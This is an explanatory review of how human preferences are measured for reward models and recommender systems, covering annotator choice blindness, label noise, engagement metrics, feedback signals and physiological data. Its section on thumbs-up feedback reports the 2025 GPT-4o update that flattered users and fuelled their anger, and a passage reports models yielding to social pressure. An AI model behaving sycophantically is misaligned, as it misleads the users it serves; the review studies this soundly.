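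They explained these choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had been handed, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants were too polite to object.

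The same group later repeated the experiment with jam and tea. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on the kind of judgement used to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of such comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine participants missed all four.

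One of them had chosen an explanation of why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But most of the justifications were not like this:

| What the justification matched | Share of the 200 swaps |
| --- | --- |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
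| Neither, because it was too vague | 35.5% |
| The participant pointed out the swap | 9.0% |

In a third of cases, people seem to have retained something of their original choice even though they did not object. If we include what they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

The 91% figure needs several qualifications. The sample was small, and Wu's margin of error (86 to 94%) is probably too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent, even though all 18 detections came from 11 people. The page also hid the other answer and the A/B labels, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both answers on screen. Most importantly, the website recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap corrupted no labels. The experiment shows that asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors, but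 it doesn't show that any of the choices were arbitrary.

Replacing annotators with language models may not help. Wu had 15 models from 2024 and 2025 choose between answers, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the opposite. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some spotted the false statement by relying on the reasons they had already written in the conversation. When the models first gave only a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still rejected nearly all the false statements. Social pressure was much more effective than misdirection. The typical model gave in 91% of the time when the user said that the other answer was much better and asked for a second look.

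### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu next measured how much damage wrong labels would do if they got into the data. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, each with one answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Wu switched the labels on 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the pairs at random, trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels.

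The average margin, the chosen answer's lead in score over the rejected one, had halved by 16% corruption in the smaller model and by 33% in the larger. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of the difference. Suppose nine annotators in ten would choose answer A over answer B. A's score is then ln 9 = 2.20 higher than B's. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons and its lead falls by about half, to 1.05. Accuracy does not change, because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

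Smaller margins therefore do harm only if the ranking of answers also changes. If every margin shrank by half, the model would rank all answers exactly as before. At 10% corruption, the smaller model disagreed with the clean one on 11% of test pairs, and at 30% corruption it disagreed on 20%. Accuracy fell by much less because many of the changes turned a wrong verdict into a right one. Still, a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of the clean model's advantage over guessing, since that model was right only about 67% of the time.

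Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many. Wu switched the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and separately on the 30% with the largest. The smaller model disagreed with the one trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs in the first case and only 23% in the second. The 40% was nearly as high as when half of all labels were wrong at random.

Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most of what a reward model learns. This must be incomplete, because under the training loss a mislabelled clear case produces a large update in the wrong direction. Perhaps the many remaining clear cases correct that update, since similar features separate good answers from bad in all of them, while little in the data corrects a reversed close call. The result is worrying because annotators are also most likely to waver on close calls.

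Wu tested whether the damage affected a chatbot's answers by using Best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models selected from them, and the clean reward model scored the selections. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased. The reward model trained with half the labels switched did no better than choosing an answer at random. Yet every reward model, including that one, gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

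Some of this was bound to happen, because switching half the labels at random removes all the information in them, and the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who watches only the reward model's own scores would see steady improvement whether or not the labels were corrupted. The grader was also a reward model, so the test measures how far the corrupted models departed from the clean one, not whether people would have liked the answers less.

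### Four kinds of response

Random label errors are the simplest case. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that before deciding how to combine annotators' responses, developers should ask whether the responses are preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Non-attitude.** The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preference.** The annotator forms a judgement on the spot, and it depends on what the question makes prominent.
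- **Measurement artefact.** The annotator misreads the scale, or doesn't read the answer.
- **Genuine preference.** The annotator holds a real attitude, though possibly not a settled one.

One proposal includes four tests of consistency. An annotator can rate the same item again later, rate a reworded version with the same meaning, see a pair in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value. Failing the first test suggests a non-attitude, and failing the second suggests a constructed preference.

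Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange twice with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. They classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artefacts and one case as a genuine but unsettled preference.

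Those percentages cover only cases that had already failed the test, so we can't infer from them how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification also relied partly on judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were likely to count as non-attitudes.

The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. Three pairs of requests had essentially the same meaning. Annotators scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

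For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the filtering left a stricter group.

Ghafouri and colleagues, though, measure inconsistency differently, by how widely each person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to how widely that person's scores varied in general. Someone who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a serious one at 90 looks inconsistent by this measure but may just be distinguishing carefully between them. The reversals also came from simulated panels of five people, and small panels are unstable. Seventeen verdicts changed when the simulation drew only on the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when it drew only on the less consistent half. The result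 shows that the choice of annotators affects harm verdicts, but not that the excluded annotators lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Telling a weak preference from a constructed one

Many comparisons have clear answers. If one chatbot reply answers the question and the other only repeats it, nearly everyone will prefer the first, however they feel about greetings or role models. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ordinary comparisons are like this, and that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

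Choice blindness is also weaker evidence against stable preferences than it first appears. Ana could reliably prefer one song to another and still forget, a minute later, which of two unfamiliar recordings she had picked. To notice a swap, she has to remember her choice and trust her memory over what is on the page. Neither Wu nor Johansson and colleagues tested whether people would make the same choice again without interference. Wu cites follow-up experiments that offer stronger evidence for construction, in which people who had accepted a swapped face carried the altered preference into later choices. If telling people that they chose something makes them like it more, their preference was at least partly open to construction.

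Repeating the same question is not enough to distinguish a weak but stable preference from one that depends on the wording. Suppose Ben compares songs A and B 40 times, well spaced out, and chooses A 30 times. Half the trials ask "Which would you rather hear again?" and the other half ask "Which is the better song?" If he chooses A about 15 times under each wording, he has a weak preference that holds across both. If he chooses it 19 times under one and 11 under the other, the total is the same, but his choice depends heavily on the wording. In that case, averaging more answers to the first wording would give a more precise estimate of his preference under that wording, but not of a preference that holds across both.

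| | Same question again | New wording, order or method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak preference | Answers vary, but one option wins more often | The same option wins about as often |
| Constructed preference | Answers may be very steady | The balance shifts in a predictable direction |
| No preference | Answers are close to a coin toss, or follow a habit such as picking the left-hand option | The winner changes with the habit, or there is still no winner |

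A reworded question has to mean the same thing as the original, which can be hard to arrange. Ben might think song A is better but want to hear song B again, so asking which is better and asking which he wants to hear again would correctly measure two different preferences. Reversing the order of the songs is a cleaner test because it can't change what the question means. Comparing choices with prices is also cleaner than rewording, since both should depend on how much the person wants the bet. By that test, the student who repeatedly chose the safe bet but repeatedly asked a higher price for the long shot had a constructed preference, even though both answers were stable.

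Someone with no preference can be hard to distinguish from someone who likes both options equally. It helps to offer "no opinion" as an answer and to check whether their choices predict anything else they do.

Most annotation projects couldn't ask each person about one pair 40 times, but they can spread the test over many people and pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and adding reworded versions where the stakes justify it. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. These checks would still miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer means "kind". That annotator's preferences are stable and genuine, but they are about informativeness rather than kindness.

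## What do clicks, viewing time and chatbot conversations reveal?

If the wording of a question can change the answer, one alternative is to record what people do instead of asking them. When Ana opens her music service, it logs the songs on her screen, their order, which one she plays and when she stops it. It does this for every listener on every visit.

Services differ in which actions they use. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with a tweet, including retweeting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. To train such a predictor, developers label each action 1 if the user took it and 0 if not, and then fit a model to estimate the probability of each action from the user's history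 and the item's features.

A ranking algorithm also has to combine these probabilities, typically by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45, so it ranks higher despite being less likely to be liked. If most of those replies are angry, the algorithm is treating anger as a sign of appeal. Developers have to choose the weights, because the log doesn't show what a reply meant.

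### Correcting for what people saw

The zeros are ambiguous too. If Ben never played a song, he may have disliked it, or he may never have scrolled far enough to see it.

Suppose a service shows two songs on a page, one above the other. Visitors always notice the top song, but notice the lower one only a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 visits, the service puts song A on top 800 times and song B on top 200 times.

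| | Plays from the top slot | Plays from the lower slot | Raw total | Corrected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song A | 80 | 5 | 85 | 80 + 4 × 5 = 100 |
| Song B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 + 4 × 40 = 200 |

The raw totals put A slightly ahead. But people who noticed B were twice as likely to play it. The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, where the "propensity" is the probability that a visitor noticed the item. Each play counts as one divided by that probability:

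estimated appeal = (1 / number of visits) × sum of (1 / propensity) over all plays

Each play from the lower slot therefore counts as four, to make up for visitors who would have played the song but didn't notice it. The estimated chance that someone who notices a song will play it is 10% for A and 20% for B.

A service can find the propensities by shuffling the order for a small share of visits and comparing how often people play the same song from each slot. The correction makes the totals less precise. In this example, chance variation in B's corrected total is about twice what it would be if every visitor had noticed the song. If people noticed a slot only once in a hundred visits, a single accidental click there would count as a hundred plays. Developers often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping brings back some of the bias. The correction also can't help with a song that the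 service never shows, and it is inaccurate if people trust the top slot and play whatever is in it.

Exposure strongly affects what people watch. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of choice to the viewing of two million Netflix users in the United States, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. The model gives each title a value for each user, plus a bonus if the home page recommends it. On average, recommending a title to an ordinary user tripled the chance that they would watch it.

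They then compared people to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't get the recommendation. About 51% of the difference in viewing would exist without any recommendation, because the first group was already keener on the title. Another 7% was the boost that a recommendation gives with any user, and 42% was the extra boost from recommending the title to people it suits. A service that treated the whole difference as a sign of taste would therefore overrate the titles it already promotes.

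These figures depend on the assumption that, after the model accounted for the information available to the recommender, the remaining variation in what Netflix showed was as good as random. A separate randomised experiment supports the model. When the experiment changed how prominent different categories were, the resulting shifts in viewing correlated at 0.86 with the model's predictions.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

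Correcting for exposure gives a better estimate of what people would choose, but they may regret their choices. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online services to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

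Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while she is still interested, and after each item she stays interested with probability *q*. She also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The impulsive self cares only about the item on the screen. With probability *p*, which they call "moreishness", that item is tempting enough that she moves on to the next one without thinking.

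A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user is still interested and gains *v* − *W* per item. In the second, she has had enough but keeps going on impulse, losing *W* each time. Adding up the phases gives

average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The reflective self anticipates all this and stays away if the benefit would be negative. With *v* at 1.5, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.9, making the content more moreish has these effects:

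| Moreishness *p* | Average items per session | Average benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

As moreishness increases, sessions get longer and the user benefits less, until she abruptly quits. Sessions are longest at the level of moreishness where she gets no benefit.

Better content can also lengthen sessions. If *p* stays at 0 and her interest lasts for 14 items instead of 10, her benefit rises from 5 to 7. A company that sees her sessions grow from 10 items to 14 can't tell from their length whether her benefit has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. This problem arises even though the company in the model wants only to make its users happy.

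Session length can mislead even when the user has no impulsive self. She gets a net benefit of 4 from twenty items worth 1.2 each, but 5 from ten items worth 1.5 each. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Those conditions could hold for a library of lectures on one subject, but they are a poor fit for a feed that mixes news, gossip and friends' photographs.

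Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at which item people choose instead of how long they stay. Each item has an "enrichment", the value the person really wants from it, and a "temptation", its immediate pull. A choice depends on a weighted mix of the two. Say enrichment counts for a quarter of the mix when Ana chooses what to do with her evening:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
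| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Good comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, Ana will scroll on her phone instead and get an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, she will watch it and get 5. Recommending the most enriching item can fail because people don't choose it. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and later saw it on a 15-hour flight.

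The best recommendation also depends on what Ana would otherwise do. If she should be revising for an exam, the service may help her most by recommending something dull, or nothing, but a company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to do that.

Users can try to train the algorithm themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to plan. Suppose Ana wants calm music while she works, but most listeners prefer a singer whose songs distract her. A calm song is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's is worth 8. If she skips the singer, she loses 8 now and gains 2 on each later song, so skipping is worthwhile only if she plans over more than five songs, counting the one she skips. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, she would have to plan over more than 20.

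A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the singer's music keeps Ana listening twice as long as calm music and each press lowers her utility by 1, the threshold falls from 5 songs to 3.5, because she can signal her taste while still playing some of the singer's songs. These results are purely theoretical and assume that the algorithm can work out every user's strategy.

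### What users say about their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared engagement and stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users through an online platform for paid research. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

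Overall, readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those they would have seen with the newest first, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. In its own experiments, Twitter had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first.

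The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and ten tweets on one occasion can't show how a feed affects someone over months. Still, each person judged both sets of tweets, so differences between people can't explain the result. The algorithm found tweets that people wanted slightly more, but it did badly at choosing political tweets.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed based on stated preference, using the ten tweets that each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but it had the drawback that this was mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. According to Milli and colleagues, an earlier study of Facebook found the opposite for race and religion, where engagement ranking showed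 people more of their own group and using stated preferences reduced this. People may deliberately prefer their political allies in a way that they don't prefer people of their own race or religion.

Behavioural data have advantages, though. Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, and people can easily give the answer that sounds best, whereas watching a three-hour film to appear cultured takes three hours. Zielnicki and colleagues cite research linking both the amount and the variety of people's viewing to long-term satisfaction and to whether they keep subscribing. All of them worked for Netflix or were paid by it, but they decline to quantify the value of recommendations to users.

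Behaviour that takes time or effort can still be strategic. Shirali cites two studies in which people changed what they engaged with to influence later recommendations. Someone can also spend three hours on a film because they couldn't stop watching.

### Thumbs-up and sycophancy

Chatbot companies have similar logs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the aim of making conversations more engaging. The company trained models to predict several reactions to each reply, including whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or send written feedback.

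In a small test, the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up largely agreed with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

| Pattern in the data | What a reward based on it would favour |
| --- | --- |
| Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer | Wordy answers over useful questions |
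| Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes | Flattery |
| The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role play and making images | Signs of a popular activity, whatever the quality of the reply |
| Earlier messages already show whether the user is happy | Replies in cheerful conversations, whether or not they are good |

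Meta therefore based its reward mainly on the annotators' comparisons. It used the two predictions only as extra scores when choosing which of several generated replies to train on.

The annotator-based reward could also be misleading. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, a much higher rate than for successful versions. But activity per active user fell by 2.9%, an example of over-optimising a reward model. Version 12 also used many more emojis.

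Meta ran an A/B test of each version, giving it to a random group of users for a week and comparing them with users of the existing version. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbot and 19.4% in how much active users used it. Those gains could mean that the conversations became more worthwhile, more moreish or both, but a week of engagement data can't show which, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues give.

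On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated test results had looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

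OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves. The A/B result is more troubling because the usual remedy for a misleading reward is to check it against real users, and here the users' immediate reactions were also misleading.

### Learning from the next message

A user's next message can carry much more information than a thumb. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT:

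| Type of message | Share |
| --- | --- |
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.5% |
| Same request repeated | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Users tried again with feedback about 21 times as often as they praised an answer. After the fifth exchange, these attempts made up 83% of their messages. A message like "Could you provide more details?" suggests that the answer fell short and how to improve it.

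Jin and colleagues turned these messages into pairwise comparisons. They gave the chatbot its earlier answer and the user's follow-up, and asked it to write a better version. The rewrite became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original.

When there was no follow-up, the researchers used the person's history. A language model summarised each user's past conversations into a short description of their preferences. The chatbot then wrote 64 answers to a request, a reward model scored them against that description, and the chatbot was trained to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Descriptions of 5,000 users suggested that preferences varied considerably. About 50% preferred full answers and 36% concise ones, while 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner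 could follow.

Both methods beat the alternatives at personalising answers and following instructions, and a study with human judges found the same trend. Training on rewrites also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, although the feedback in that experiment came from simulated users who pointed out mathematical errors.

The training pairs are partly artificial. No user saw the rewrites, so nobody confirmed that they were improvements. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so the data no longer contained the answers users had reacted to. A user's second attempt at a request also isn't always a complaint, since people may think of something to add after reading a good answer.

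A cruder method is to look for particular words. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, lower a score when the user's next message contains words such as "incorrect" or "redo", and raise it for words such as "thanks". They use the score to adjust which of the user's stored preferences the chatbot consults. This reduced the effort required of simulated users. Real users, however, may say thanks only out of politeness, as Meta found with the thumbs-up.

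### Combining behaviour with surveys

Services can better estimate what users value by giving more weight to behaviour that is likely to reflect it. Anwar and colleagues describe methods that use whether people come back later, or that use presses of a "show me less of this" button to help interpret more common actions. But few people press such buttons, and people return to things they regret, so services also need to ask some users directly what they value.

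Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small survey to find out what kind of content a service has, and then how far to trust the much larger log. For example, the service could ask people how many items they had wanted to view. If they say 10 but viewed 14 on average, then *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4, so moreishness is 0.8 and longer sessions are a bad sign. Asking about satisfaction after each session can also help. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

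Experiments with the service's design can check those answers. If the service suggests a break and many people leave at once, they were probably staying on impulse. If playing the next video automatically lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip probably creates a stronger urge to keep watching. Eliminating regretted time would be a poor goal, however, because a service that nobody used would achieve it.

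Anwar and colleagues estimate each item's enrichment and temptation separately by combining choices with ratings. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing, because rating involves more reflection. Suppose enrichment has a weight of one quarter in Ana's choices and three quarters in her ratings, with temptation making up the rest. If the documentary scores 3.5 when she chooses and 6.5 when she rates, its enrichment must be 8 and its temptation 2. In practice the weights are unknown, so the method has to estimate them too. It also requires a short survey about how worthwhile people find what they do when they aren't using the service.

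In simulations, recommendations based on these estimates gave people more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks or ratings alone. One simulation started from real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the data didn't include the options people had chosen from, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the clicks. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The next step would be to test the method on a working service and ask people some weeks later whether they were glad they had watched what they did.

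## What do gaze, facial expression and bodily arousal add?

Ana looks at two album covers for a few seconds before she picks one. A click log omits those seconds, but cameras and skin sensors can record them. The recordings might show how she feels about each cover or how sure she is of her choice.

| Signal | What the equipment records | Typical features | What it can show about liking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
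| Gaze | Where the eyes point, many times a second | Time spent on each option, number of looks, switches between options | Which option has her attention and often which she will choose, but not why |
| Pupil size | Pupil diameter, usually from the same camera | Average diameter, compared with the moment before | How strongly she reacts, mixed up with mental effort and lighting |
| Face | Video | Movements of particular facial muscles, nods, shakes of the head | Sometimes whether she is pleased, though a smile has several meanings |
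| Skin conductance | Sweat on the palm, through electrodes | Size of the rise after a song starts | How strongly she reacts |
| Heart rate | Time between beats | Slowing or speeding up over a few seconds | How strongly she reacts or attends |

### Strong reactions, good or bad

Psychologists distinguish arousal, how strongly someone reacts, from valence, whether the reaction is pleasant. Sweating, heartbeat and pupil size depend on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates bodily functions without deliberate control. Wang, Baird and colleagues (2018) explain in *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance* that researchers commonly use skin conductance as an index of the system's activating branch and heart rate as an index of its calming branch.

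These changes are part of the orienting response, in which the body directs its resources to something important, whether it is a threat or a reward. According to *Orienting and Emotional Perception*, pleasant and unpleasant pictures both make people's palms sweat more and their pupils widen more than neutral pictures, and the most arousing pictures have the largest effect. The heart also slows more for emotional pictures than for neutral ones.

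Suppose Ana's liking for songs ranges from −5 to +5, and her skin conductance tracks only the distance from zero. A reading of 4 could then mean that she loves a song or that she can't bear it. Playing the song ten more times would make the reading more precise, but would not show whether she likes the song.

Wider pupils don't reliably indicate liking either. Hess and Polt found that people's pupils dilated at pictures of half-naked members of the opposite sex, but *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal* points out that unpleasant pictures have the same effect. Pupils also widen with mental effort, as they did in a memory experiment by Kahneman and Beatty when people held longer strings of digits in mind. A systematic review, *Cortical modulation of pupillary function*, lists studies that link wider pupils to preferred political candidates, alcoholic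 drinks and paintings, and others that link them to violence and frightened faces. Pupil size may therefore help to rank options that are all at least mildly pleasant, but it is a poor guide when some of them might upset people.

Lighting can easily obscure the effect of emotional arousal on pupil size. *Background luminance effects on pupil size associated with emotion and saccade preparation* describes an experiment in which people heard emotional sounds while viewing a dark or a bright background. With the dark background, the average pupil response was 0.40 mm for the less arousing sounds and 0.46 mm for the more arousing ones. With the bright background, it was 0.26 mm and 0.33 mm. Changing the background made about twice as much difference as changing the sound.

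Laboratory studies can control for the visual properties of images. Snowden, O'Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *The pupil's response to affective pictures*, matched fearful and neutral pictures for brightness, contrast, colour and complexity, and the fearful ones still widened pupils more. Researchers cannot do this matching for the album covers that a listener browses on a bus.

### Trust in a music recommender

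Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, recorded ratings, pupil size and EEG together. They tested 30 people and excluded two who seemed to get little reward from music. Each person used three recommenders, which predicted before every ten-second clip whether the listener would like it. The predictions were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, depending on the recommender, judged by ratings the listener had given about three months earlier.

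The ratings were the most informative. Listeners trusted the 80% recommender most and the 20% one least, and the difference appeared within the first ten songs. The announcements also changed how much people enjoyed the music. A "dislike" announcement lowered the rating of a song the listener had previously liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and a "like" announcement raised the rating of a disliked song by 0.55. When Cheung and colleagues compared ratings of the same songs, "dislike" announcements lowered the ratings slightly more if they came from the 80% recommender.

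In the EEG recordings, one brain rhythm over the front of the head was weaker with the 80% recommender than with the other two. A different rhythm weakened as song ratings rose.

Pupil size did not differ between recommenders while the announcement was on screen. During the music, pupils were wider for liked songs than for disliked ones if the 80% recommender had announced "dislike", but narrower if the 20% recommender had. Listeners seemed to have learned that "dislike" from the 20% recommender meant they would probably like the song, so their pupils appear to have widened with surprise rather than with liking. Wider pupils before the music were associated with slightly higher ratings afterwards, possibly because alert listeners respond more strongly to whatever comes next.

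Cheung and colleagues compared averages across many trials. They did not combine the three sources into one model or try to predict how much a new listener would trust a recommender. The experiment shows that trust has correlates in the brain and the eyes, but a developer who already knows how often a recommender is right might gain nothing by measuring them.

### Reading rewards from faces

A facial expression, unlike sweat, can indicate whether someone is pleased. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to use people's facial expressions to teach a computer agent.

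Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told them that a camera was recording their reactions but did not ask them to teach the taxi or to react in any particular way.

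Software extracted head position and the activity of facial muscles from each frame of video, and converted head movements into frequencies that could reveal nods and shakes. A neural network then learned to predict, from a short window of these features, which of the three events had just happened. The window extended past the event because people often react late. The network's input did not include the taxi or the grid, so in principle it could interpret reactions to a different task.

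Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the videos with the objects disguised and ranking the three events from best to worst. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average score from guessing, they scored between −0.18 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.21, and only one did clearly better than chance.

The network also beat guessing on episodes it had not been trained on. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi changed its driving in response to their faces, and in nine sessions out of ten it earned more than a taxi driving at random. The researchers then applied a version of the network to 14 of the original viewers watching a robot sort rubbish. After averaging over the viewers, its ranking of eight robot performances scored 0.70 on the same scale.

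These results are good for such a small dataset, but Cui and colleagues compared them only with chance. They did not test whether a viewer pressing a "good" or "bad" button would have taught the taxi faster, and they expected deliberate feedback to be more informative over the same period. The events were also clearly good or bad for all viewers, who were paid by the same rule. Ana's reaction to two songs she likes almost equally would be much harder to read.

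A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Cui and colleagues cite research suggesting that people use expressions partly to influence others, and that an expression's meaning varies with the person and the situation. There is also evidence that people from different cultures read faces differently. The viewers sat in an isolated room, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react when watching with friends. Some later work doesn't rely on faces. Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) used fNIRS with 25 people in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, partly because other systems often require unnatural expressions or gestures.

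### The last look before a choice

Gaze is more closely connected to choice. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people a text prompt and two AI-generated images, and asked which image they preferred. Each person judged 60 pairs, taking about 11 seconds on each. They looked at both images equally until about a second before choosing, then shifted their gaze towards the one they were going to pick. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

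A model that knew only where each person looked last predicted the choice 76% of the time. This is of limited use, since the key press followed almost at once and revealed the choice anyway. The other gaze features predicted 68% of choices. People had looked slightly longer at the image they chose (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and had returned to it more often.

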